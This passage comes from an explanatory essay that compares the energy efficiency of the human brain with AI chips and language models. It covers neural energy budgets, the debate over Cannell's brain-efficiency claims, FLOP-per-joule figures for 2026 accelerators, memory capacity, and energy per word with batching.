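Other researchers divide the total differently, and the division is much less certain than the total itself. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, cites evidence from rats and humans that signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else, which is hard to reconcile with Lennie's 13%. Karbowski also reports that in corrected budgets, synapses use more energy than spikes, probably because Attwell and Laughlin assumed too low a rate of transmitter release.

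William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy budget differently, into computation and communication. They count a neuron's adding up of inputs until it fires as computation, and its sending of spikes as communication. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they estimated that long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. In a revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they lowered their estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Lennie's figures imply about 0.3 watts for the currents in receiving neurons across the whole cortex, so this part is small in both budgets.

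These figures are for the energy cells get from ATP, whereas the usual 20 watts is the energy in the brain's glucose. One ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, or 8.6 × 10^-20 joules, according to *Cytoskeletal Signaling*. In Lennie's estimate, the cortex uses 44% of the brain's glucose, or about 9 watts, but gets less than 5 watts of ATP from it. Cells lose the rest as heat when they make the ATP.

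### Energy per synaptic event

Dividing the brain's power by its synaptic events gives an average energy for each event. With 10^14 synapses and 0.7 spikes per second,

20 watts ÷ (0.7 × 10^14 events per second) ≈ 2.9 × 10^-13 joules,

or about 0.3 picojoules. With 10^15 synapses it is a tenth of that. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, offers a check from measured glucose use and synapse counts: a synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per second. At 0.7 events per second, that is 20 to 34 femtojoules per event.

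All of these averages include upkeep. Dividing Lennie's figure for the energy used by a spike by the 17,500 contacts it reaches gives the extra energy that one more event would take, about 137,000 ATP, or 12 femtojoules.

| Basis | Energy per synaptic event | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, 10^14 synapses | 290 femtojoules | 100 million |
| Whole brain, 10^15 synapses | 29 femtojoules | 10 million |
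| Primate cortex, from Karbowski | 20 to 34 femtojoules | 7 to 11 million |
| One extra spike, from Lennie | 12 femtojoules | 4 million |

An event may involve several bits, but using Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 4.7 bits per synapse shrinks the multiples by less than a factor of five. Levy and Calvert, using their own method, also found that a neuron's computation uses far more than the minimum possible energy per bit, by a factor of about 10^8.

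Part of the gap exists because a working signal has to stand out from noise, which takes more than erasing one bit. An ion that crosses the roughly 70 millivolts of a neuron's membrane gains only about 2.6 kT, not much more than the random energy of heat. A single ion therefore can't carry a dependable message, so neurons use very large numbers of them. By Lennie's figures, pumping out the sodium that enters a receiving neuron takes about 70,000 ATP per contact, enough to move about 200,000 ions.

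A spike takes more energy the farther it travels, because it has to change the membrane's voltage along the whole axon, and the pump must then restore the ions along all of it. Lennie's figures imply about 0.7 picojoules per millimetre of axon, some 200 million times the Landauer limit. Cells also use energy to collect and repackage the molecules that carry the signal from the end of the axon to the next cell.

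### How the brain saves energy

Spikes take a lot of energy, so the brain can save energy by using few of them. Suppose a group of 100 neurons represents things by which of them are active. With 50 active, there are about 10^29 possible patterns, enough for 96 bits, or 1.9 bits per active neuron. With only 3 active, there are 161,700 patterns, enough for 17 bits, but that is 5.8 bits per active neuron. The best fraction of neurons to have active depends on how much energy silent neurons use. In Lennie's budget, a burst of 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds takes over 100 times as much energy as keeping the cell at rest for that time. With that ratio, an earlier model by Levy and Robert Baxter gives a best fraction of about 3%. Attwell and Laughlin's rodent budget allows up to 15%.

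Lennie calculated that the human cortex could not sustain bursts of firing in even 3% of its neurons at once. If all the other neurons were silent, it could support these bursts in 1 neuron in 312. The brain's total energy use barely changes with mental effort, so blood flow has to shift towards busy regions. Functional MRI scans detect this shift. Lennie suggests that attention may exist partly because the brain doesn't have enough energy to run all its regions hard at once.

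Another saving comes from keeping each weight in the synapse that uses it. In his online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell (2022) estimated that if a chip held 10^15 bits of weights in memory 3 centimetres away, reading them all once would use about 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. If the chip fetched a weight only when a spike arrived, 0.7 times per second, rather than fetching every weight at every step, it would need about 2 kilowatts, still 100 times the brain's power.

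Neurons are also slow. They fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second, both about a million times slower than in a computer chip. Slowness reduces power because fewer signals pass each second, and the low voltage that goes with it reduces the energy of each signal. The energy needed to charge a membrane or wire rises with the square of the voltage, so charging it to 70 millivolts takes about 200 times less energy than charging it to the 1 volt that Cannell uses for chips. The brain in effect uses its energy to run a huge memory slowly. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster.

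Low precision saves energy at each synapse. The number of ions in a signal varies randomly, typically by about √N around an average of N. Halving the relative error, which adds one bit of precision, therefore takes four times as many ions. Precision of 8 bits needs about 65,000 ions, while 4.7 bits needs about 700. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* describes neurons that keep their synaptic currents small, which loses some information but saves energy. Synapses that often fail to release transmitter also save energy, because a failure triggers no current in the receiving cell.

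Finally, the brain packs its wiring densely in three dimensions, which keeps distances short. According to Lennie, one cubic millimetre of human cortex contains 40,000 neurons, 700 million synapses and 4 kilometres of axon, with an average axon diameter of 0.3 micrometres. As brains get larger, though, long-range wiring takes up a growing share of the space. *Beyond scaling* (2026) calls this a geometric trap, which different groups of animals have escaped in different ways, such as staying small or connecting a smaller fraction of their neurons over long distances.

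### Is the brain near the physical optimum?

The brain could save energy in all these ways and still be far from any physical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, said that the brain's massive energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has heavily optimised it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and pointed out that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Both could be right if evolution optimised the brain well but had poor materials to work with.

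Cannell made a stronger claim, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. This matters for forecasts of AI because, if the brain is near the limit, computers would have made most of their possible efficiency gains by the time they matched it. If the brain is a million times less efficient than hardware could be, they could keep improving for a long time afterward.

The argument uses electronvolts (eV), each equal to 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or about 50 times the Landauer limit. It runs as follows:

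1. A bit needs energy to withstand noise. At 0.02 eV, about the Landauer limit, a switch errs almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it errs about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV it is reliable.
2. A wire is a chain of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and a signal loses one bit's worth of energy at each tile. That gives 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 0.1 eV, and 100 at 1 eV. Wires in real chips fall in this range.
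3. The brain has about 10^9 metres of wiring, which carries some 10 bits per second. At 1 eV per nanometre this takes at least 1 watt.
4. A synapse does the work of an analog multiplication at up to 8 bits of precision. That takes about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 eV each, or roughly 10^-15 joules. For 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.
5. The minimum is therefore 1 or 2 watts, and the brain uses about 10 by Cannell's count.

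Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had found Jake Cannell's argument persuasive and offered money for a technical check of it in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. More than 100 comments followed, and commenters criticized the wire estimate most heavily.

There is no physical minimum to the energy needed to move a bit. DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. spxtr, a commenter who works in nanoelectronics, objected that signals travel along a wire as electric and magnetic fields, not by hopping from electron to electron, and that the energy loss depends on the wire's material, shape and voltage.

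spxtr also worked out a counterexample. Of 1 watt sent into a 100-metre coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 are lost as heat. Given the thermal noise, information theory allows the cable to carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below Cannell's lowest figure. This is a theoretical rate for a thick cable, and nobody could wire a chip that way, but a law of thermodynamics would have to hold for thick cables too. Cannell replied that in larger wires the tiles should be longer, which brings the model back into line with the cable. If the tile length has to change with the wire, though, the model no longer sets a general minimum.

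The agreement with real chips has a more ordinary explanation. According to figures that spxtr cites, a wire on one Intel process has a capacitance of at least 150 femtofarads per millimetre. Charging one millimetre of it to half a volt takes about 40 femtojoules. Chips use voltages like this because their transistors need them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who also entered the contest, estimated that a wire could in principle carry a readable signal at less than a millivolt, which would cut the energy loss by a factor of about a million. Byrnes considered this very hard to build.

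DaemonicSigil also disputed how much energy must be lost to make a bit reliable. Holding a bit reliably may take 1 eV, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and physics requires only the Landauer minimum to escape as heat. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses all the energy used to hold the bit, as does the brain. This fairly describes existing machines, but Cannell is conceding that no law of physics requires the loss.

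The synapse estimate has a similar weakness, because nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analog. DaemonicSigil put the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for an analog one. Cannell called this nonsense, saying it ignored how real multipliers work and the wires inside them. But even if a multiplier erased 500 bits in its intermediate steps, the minimum would be only about 10 eV, hundreds of times lower than the analog figure. The estimate also depends on the assumed precision. If each extra bit requires four times as many ions, Cannell's minimum would be roughly a hundred times lower at 4.7 bits than at 8. Cannell expected the most precise synapses to account for most of the total, and noted that 100,000 carriers is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane at a real synapse.

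Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose views Cannell was arguing against, made a simpler objection, which spxtr quotes. Each spike sends thousands of ions and transmitter molecules across membranes, and the cell then has to pump them all back, irreversibly. Yudkowsky could not see how this process could come within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that precise analog signals need many carriers. This explains why a synapse built from ions would use so many, but not why a computer would have to be built that way.

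Cannell also argued that the brain could not be much smaller, because a smaller surface would have to shed the same heat. His essay calculated that shrinking it tenfold would raise its temperature to about 1,180 kelvins. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post replied that blood cools the brain by direct contact, that shorter wires would produce less heat, and that a machine could use liquid nitrogen. Cannell countered that halving the radius cuts the surface to a quarter but the heat only to a half. Cooling does limit how dense a computer can be, but the essay's temperatures come from the wrong formula, one for objects that cool only by radiating.

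During these exchanges, Cannell accepted that the claim should be about "conventional computation", which excludes reversible computers. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a layman, paid four critics $150 each, including Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel reported becoming "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

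The essay's sound claims are mostly about engineering. The brain saves a lot of energy by storing weights at its synapses and running slowly, and any machine with the same energy budget would face the same trade-off between speed and memory. The wire comparison also holds for present-day chips, since Lennie's 0.7 picojoules per millimetre of axon is about seven times Cannell's figure for a reliable bit in a wire. The claim that physics leaves little room for improvement doesn't hold, because it assumes that physics requires the voltages and analog signals of existing systems.

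## How many operations per joule do chips deliver, and is the brain still ahead?

The best AI chips of 2026 peak at about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is within the range of estimates for the brain. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is still about three times more efficient than these chips by their data-sheet figures, and probably tens of times more efficient in real use. The chips are ahead on a lower estimate of the brain's computing, and the brain is ahead by a factor of hundreds or thousands on a higher one.

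### Peak efficiency of current accelerators

Manufacturers usually state a chip's power as thermal design power, the heat the cooling system must be able to remove while the chip is under heavy load. The speeds below are dense ratings, which assume the chip carries out every multiplication, including those by zero.

| Accelerator | Format | Peak FLOP/s | Power | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
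| Nvidia H100 | FP16 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Google Ironwood | FP16 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1,085 W | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| Google Ironwood | FP8 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 1,085 W | 4.3 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | FP4 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1,400 W | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | FP8 | over 5 × 10^15 | 750 W | 6.7 × 10^12 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | FP4 | over 1.0 × 10^16 | 750 W | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| Google TPU 8t | FP4 | 1.3 × 10^16 | not stated | about 8.5 × 10^12 |
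| Nvidia Rubin | FP16 | 4.0 × 10^15 | 2,300 W | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia Rubin | FP8 | 1.75 × 10^16 | 2,300 W | 7.6 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia Rubin | FP4 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,300 W | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| AMD MI455X | FP4 | 4.0 × 10^16 | over 2,000 W, unconfirmed | under 2.0 × 10^13 |

The H100's efficiency figure comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. Epoch AI also listed Meta's MTIA accelerator at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in the same format. Nvidia's published specifications give Rubin's speeds. *Vera Rubin* (2026), an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives Rubin's power and the figures for Blackwell Ultra.

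According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has two standard power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* described the higher figure as an increase from the lower. The higher setting raises a whole rack's power use by 20% but its performance by much less, so Rubin is more efficient at 1,800 watts. Even then, it can't exceed 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP per joule unless it runs faster than its rated speed. Several large operators run their chips below full power to gain this efficiency. The brain saves more energy in a similar way, by being slow.

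The figures for Google's chips are less exact. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives Ironwood's speed. The chips' 16-bit format, BF16, covers a wider range of numbers than standard FP16, but with less precision. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) puts the power use of a full system of 9,216 chips at 10 megawatts, which probably includes some equipment besides the TPUs. For the TPU 8t, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives the speed but not the power. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports about twice Ironwood's performance per watt, so the estimate above is double Ironwood's FP8 figure. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*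 page still listed the TPU 8t as "coming soon".

Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives minimum speeds within a 750-watt limit. AMD lists the fastest FP4 arithmetic of any chip here for its MI455X but gives no power figure. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* suggests the chip draws more than 2 kilowatts, so it could be somewhat more or less efficient than Rubin.

Most of the progress since the H100 comes from shorter number formats. In each chip's best format, Rubin performs 11 times as many operations per joule as the H100, but in FP16 it is only about 25% more efficient. Chip designers are putting their effort into FP8 and FP4. Rubin does about 3.5 times as much FP4 arithmetic as the first Blackwell chips, but only 1.6 times as much in FP16. In FP64, the format for scientific computing, Rubin performs 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, roughly a thousandth of its best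 figure.

### What the peak leaves out

A peak rating in FP4 is only useful if FP4 is precise enough for the job. Four bits can represent just 16 values. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 4.7 bits per synapse corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guessed that a model of the brain would need 8-bit numbers. FP8 may therefore be the fairer format for comparison with a brain, and switching to it halves Rubin's efficiency. Trained models can't use FP4 everywhere either, so designers keep longer numbers for some steps, such as the running sums, which TPUs hold in FP32 even when the multiplications are in 16 bits.

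Sparsity can inflate the rating further. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP4, 43% above its dense rating. The higher figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip may be able to skip. Nvidia doubled the ratings of earlier chips with a feature that required software to set half of the numbers to zero in a fixed pattern. Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored the feature because it made models less accurate. Rubin instead detects zeros that are already there, so the gain depends on how many it finds. Many engineers doubt that it will get near the advertised speed.

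A brain skips far more than half of its possible work. At 0.7 spikes per second per neuron, only about one synapse in 1,400 receives a spike in any given millisecond.

Breakdowns waste some computing time. Google measures this with goodput, the share of normal training progress that remains after failures and recovery. Jouppi and colleagues report goodput of 97% for the first Gemini model and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which trained on several 8,960-chip systems in different data centres. Goodput doesn't include the loss from arithmetic units that sit idle while the system is working normally, which is usually much larger.

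*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) provides evidence of that loss. Between October 2024 and January 2026, average utilisation of one older type of TPU in Google's data centres rose by 72%. Since utilisation can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 60% at the start. The chip hadn't changed, and Huang and Patterson credit better software and scheduling, among other things.

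They also used a month of power readings from all of Google's TPUs to estimate emissions per FLOP actually performed. For Ironwood, the electricity accounts for 195 grams of carbon dioxide per 10^18 FLOP, before any credit for Google's purchases of clean energy. They do not state the energy, but an assumption about the power grid gives a rough value. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 195 grams corresponds to 0.49 kilowatt-hours, or 1.8 million joules:

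10^18 FLOP ÷ (1.8 × 10^6 joules) ≈ 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

That is a little over a quarter of Ironwood's 16-bit peak. The result would be about 4 × 10^11 at 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 7 × 10^11 at 500. The readings include host computers, cooling and chips' idle time, so a busy chip would do better than this average.

Memory traffic can cause a far larger loss. Nvidia describes the generation of text as limited by memory, and gives Rubin's top reading speed as 22 terabytes per second. Suppose that a model uses each FP4 weight only once each time the chip reads it. A weight takes half a byte and its multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, so the chip can do at most

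22 × 10^12 bytes per second × 2 weights per byte × 2 FLOP per weight = 8.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

This is 1/400 of Rubin's dense peak. If the chip still drew 2,300 watts, it would deliver about 4 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, though a chip draws less than its maximum power while it waits. Operators avoid most of this loss by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight many times per read. A brain doesn't have this loss because its weights are stored in the synapses.

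Finally, some of a data centre's power never reaches a chip. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing a site's total power by the power its computing equipment uses. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives ratios of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin systems, which are entirely liquid-cooled. It also reports that very large sites can lose up to 40% of their power before it reaches the computers. Nvidia sells products to reduce that loss, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

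For a 100-megawatt site, Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubins with a combined dense FP4 rating of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule for the whole site, barely below the figure for the chip alone. But each chip's share of the site's power is 2,500 watts, and dividing by 1.1 for cooling leaves less than 2,300 watts for the chip plus its share of the other processors and the network. The chips therefore can't all run at full power at once, so the site may never reach its rated speed.

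If a comparison includes the energy used by a chip's cooling and power supply, it should arguably also include the energy used by the heart, lungs and gut that support the brain. The whole body uses about 100 watts, and counting all of it would cut the brain's efficiency by a factor of five, considerably more than the overhead of a modern data centre.

### The brain against the H100 and Rubin

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s turns into an efficiency when divided by 20 watts. For the middle value,

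10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule,

and the H100's peak is 1.4 × 10^12, so the brain is ahead by

(5 × 10^13) ÷ (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 36 times.

The other combinations are calculated the same way. The last column uses the estimate that Ironwood delivers 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule in Google's data centres.

| FLOP/s to match the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | H100, FP16 peak | Rubin, FP8 peak | Rubin, FP4 peak | Ironwood, delivered |
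|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | chip 3 times better | chip 15 times better | chip 30 times better | about equal |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | brain 36 times better | brain 7 times better | brain 3 times better | brain 80 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | brain 3,600 times better | brain 660 times better | brain 330 times better | brain 8,000 times better |

Moving down one row changes the answer by a factor of 100, more than the difference between any two chips, so the uncertainty about the brain matters more than the choice of chip.

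The break-even point is how much computing a chip could do on 20 watts. At the H100's peak efficiency it is 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and at Rubin's FP4 peak it is 3 × 10^14. If the brain's computation is equivalent to less than a chip's break-even point, that chip is more efficient. Both values lie well inside Carlsmith's range, so nobody can say with confidence whether the brain is more efficient than either chip at its peak.

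Delivered efficiency is a better match for Carlsmith's numbers, because they count operations that a program would carry out. Nobody has published fleet-wide measurements for Rubin. If Rubin delivers about a quarter of its FP8 peak, as Ironwood seems to do with its 16-bit peak, it gets 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Assuming the brain's work is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is then 26 times more efficient. That ratio is a reasonable central guess for late 2026, but it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

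### Counting synaptic operations

Olin-Ammentorp counts each synaptic event as one operation, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, more than most of the 170 surveyed accelerators deliver.

Chip ratings count a multiply-and-add as two operations. If a synaptic event corresponds to one multiply-and-add, a chip needs a rating of 7 trillion FLOP per joule, or 3.5 trillion multiply-and-adds, to match the brain's lower figure, and ten times that to match the upper one. Rubin performs 7.6 trillion multiply-and-adds per joule in FP4 and 3.8 trillion in FP8, so it passes the lower figure in both formats, though only just in FP8. The H100 performs 0.7 trillion in FP16, which is 5 to 50 times fewer than the brain. Ironwood's FP8 rating of 4.3 trillion FLOP per joule equals about 2.2 trillion multiply-and-adds, which is below the brain's lower figure, although the rating would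 appear to exceed that figure if it were not halved.

If a synaptic event takes only an addition, as in Carlsmith's low estimate, the factor of two doesn't apply and the chip's rating needs no conversion. With or without the conversion, the best chips of 2026 have reached the lower end of the brain's range at peak. Olin-Ammentorp had expected the gap to close over the following decade. No chip has reached the upper end, which assumes ten times as many synapses.

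### Why published ratios differ so much

Published comparisons range from rough parity between chips and the brain to the brain being tens of thousands of times more efficient. They differ because they make different choices about both the numerator and the denominator.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support. It puts the brain at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and assumes that computers sustain 10^12 FLOP per joule, allowing for data movement, cooling and idle time. On these figures, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times more efficient, which Sharma rounds to between 1.5 and 3.5 powers of ten. Sharma chose 10^12 by judgement, but it is within a factor of two of the estimate from Google's emissions data. If we use Rubin's dense FP4 peak instead, the brain is only 3 to 330 times more efficient.

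Sharma also concludes that Rubin is not strictly more efficient per chip than Blackwell. That is about right for FP16, but Rubin is clearly ahead on dense FP4 ratings. Sharma's FP4 figure for Blackwell, 4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule with sparsity, is at least twice what the ratings reported by Chu and colleagues imply.

Jesse, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that brains and computers are about equally efficient. Jesse took 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain and compared it with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that delivers 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts. The post gives the brain an advantage of almost 500 times. Its inputs imply far more if the brain uses 20 watts:

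- brain: 1.1 × 10^16 ÷ 20 = 5.5 × 10^14 FLOP per joule
- Fugaku: 4.5 × 10^17 ÷ (3 × 10^7) = 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule
- ratio: about 37,000

Most of this advantage comes from the choice of machine. Supercomputer rankings measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. A commenter pointed to Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020 with a data-sheet speed of 6.24 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 250 watts. That is 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which reduces the brain's advantage to a factor of 220.

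Jesse judged that computers match the brain's efficiency once we count the energy used to produce food, because solar panels turn sunlight into electricity far more efficiently than farms turn it into meals. Another commenter objected that nobody counts the losses in solar panels against a processor, so it's unfair to count the losses in the gut against the brain. Including food helps estimate how much sunlight or land a worker needs, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the brain itself computes.

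Carlsmith's highest inputs put the brain at 10^18 operations per second if neurons average 10 spikes per second. Assuming that every synapse is updated every millisecond gives the same figure. At 20 watts, the brain would then perform 5 × 10^16 operations per joule, which is 36,000 times the H100's FP16 peak and 3,300 times Rubin's FP4 peak.

| Comparison | Brain, per joule | Machine, per joule | Brain's advantage | Main reason for the result |
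|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp's lower figure, against Rubin in FP4 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 0.5 | One operation per synaptic event |
| Sharma, low | 5 × 10^13 | 10^12 | 50 | Allowance for losses in real use |
| Sharma, high | 5 × 10^15 | 10^12 | 5,000 | 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain |
| Jesse's inputs, against Fugaku | 5.5 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^10 | 37,000 | 64-bit supercomputer |
| 10^18 per second, against the H100 | 5 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 36,000 | Highest inputs, or constant updates |

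The first row counts multiply-and-adds, and the others count single operations. Across the table, the brain's figure varies by a factor of about 14,000 and the machine's by a factor of several hundred, although nearly everyone agrees that the brain uses 20 watts.

Even a large efficiency gap may matter little in practice. A third commenter on Jesse's post said that a computer as capable as a brain could use 10,000 times as much power and still cost less per hour than a worker on the local minimum wage. It would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the claim depends on the local wage and electricity price.

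### The memory gap

The brain's advantage is clearer in storage. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, based on 4.7 bits in each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Of the 170 accelerators in the survey, the one with the most memory could store 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, while AMD's MI455X has 432, still 140 to 1,400 times less than the brain.

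Large systems close the gap by combining the memory of many chips. A rack of 72 Rubins has 20.7 terabytes, so 3 racks could meet the lower estimate and 29 the higher one. heise online reports nearly 332 terabytes for a system of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, the version of Google's newest TPU designed for running trained models. A full Ironwood system has about 1,770 terabytes, three times the higher estimate.

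Storing 59 terabytes takes about 205 Rubins, which at 2,300 watts each would draw 470 kilowatts, about 24,000 times as much as a brain. Their combined FP4 peak would be 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7,000 times the 10^15 that may be enough to match the brain. A machine that stored a number for every synapse this way would therefore need most of its chips only for their memory, leaving most of their arithmetic units largely idle. The higher estimate would take ten times as many chips.

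Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues report that in the eight years from Google's first training TPU to Ironwood, 16-bit arithmetic speed per chip rose 50-fold, while memory capacity rose 12-fold and read speed about 10-fold. The fast memory on the chip itself grew only 4-fold. Olin-Ammentorp explains that each bit of this memory takes six transistors, and that recent manufacturing methods have barely shrunk it.

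Trained models use far less storage than the brain seems to have. A model with a trillion FP4 weights takes up half a terabyte, less than 1% of the lower estimate for the brain. Nobody knows how much synaptic detail a computer would have to store to match the brain's abilities.

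## How much energy does the same piece of work cost a person and an AI model?

An AI model in a busy data centre uses about as much energy to answer a short question as a human brain uses in a minute. For a job that takes a person several hours, a model may use more energy than the person's brain uses in that time, but probably less than their office does.

Comparing the energy a person and an AI model use to finish the same task avoids counting the brain's operations. However, the comparison covers only tasks that both can do, and it doesn't measure whether their answers are correct.

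### Energy per word

Speech gives the simplest comparison. The brain of a person speaking 200 words per minute uses about 6 joules per word. People usually speak at 100 to 300 words per minute, which gives a range from 12 joules per word at the slowest speed to 4 at the fastest. For language models, Olin-Ammentorp used public measurements of 12 models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. The measurements are per token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step, and Olin-Ammentorp counted two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

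*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 AI models. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, has 32 billion weights and used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on a single B200 GPU. That is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure. This covers only the GPU, and GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Including the rest of the data centre's power gives about 0.75 joules per word, an eighth of the brain's figure.

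Many models now "reason" before they answer, by writing thousands of tokens that the user may never read. On hard problems, Qwen 3 32B produced about 7,000 tokens per response and used 2,192 joules. If the final answer is 300 words long, that is 7 joules per word, slightly more than a person uses to speak a word. People also think before they answer hard questions. The brain of someone who spends ten minutes on a 300-word answer uses 12,000 joules, or 40 joules per word.

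### Why the model needs many users

These low figures depend on batching, in which a chip processes many users' requests together. Each time the chip loads the model's weights from memory, it uses them for all of those requests, so each extra request adds only some arithmetic and reading that user's conversation.

Olin-Ammentorp models this with a short formula. If b requests share a batch, k is the energy for loading the weights once and m is the extra energy for each request, then

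energy per token = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b.

For example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so it loads all the weights in about 21 milliseconds. At the chip's full power of 700 watts, that takes 15 joules, which is the value of k. Suppose m is 0.2 joules.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word | Against the brain's 6 joules per word |
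|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 30 | brain 5 times better |
| 6 | 2.7 | 5.4 | about equal |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.9 | model 7 times better |

The first row is somewhat too high, because a chip draws less than its full power while it waits for memory. Even at 400 watts, each word would take about 18 joules for a single user. Loading the weights of a smaller model, with 10 billion 8-bit weights, takes about 2 joules, and the model roughly matches the brain in energy use even with one user.

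Measurements confirm that the gain from batching is large, but it varies with the work. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) compared batches of 1 and 64 for a chain of four AI agents. Three used about 18 times less energy per bit of output in the larger batch. The fourth, which read 2,000 tokens and wrote only 120, improved much less. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues found that for ten-token answers, a batch of 16 cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with 512 tokens of context per user, but only 1.17-fold with about 4,000. Each user's text needs its own processing, so long contexts raise m, which batching can't reduce.

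Ignoring batching has also inflated some well-known estimates. In a Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) found that tests without batching and other standard techniques overstated the energy used per query by a factor of 4 to 20.

The brain serves one person and replies without waiting for other requests. A large batch makes each user wait longer between tokens, and a robot or a private computer may have no other users' requests to batch. Without large batches, the brain still uses less energy for the same work than all but fairly small models, at least on chips like the H100.

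### From one question to a day of agents

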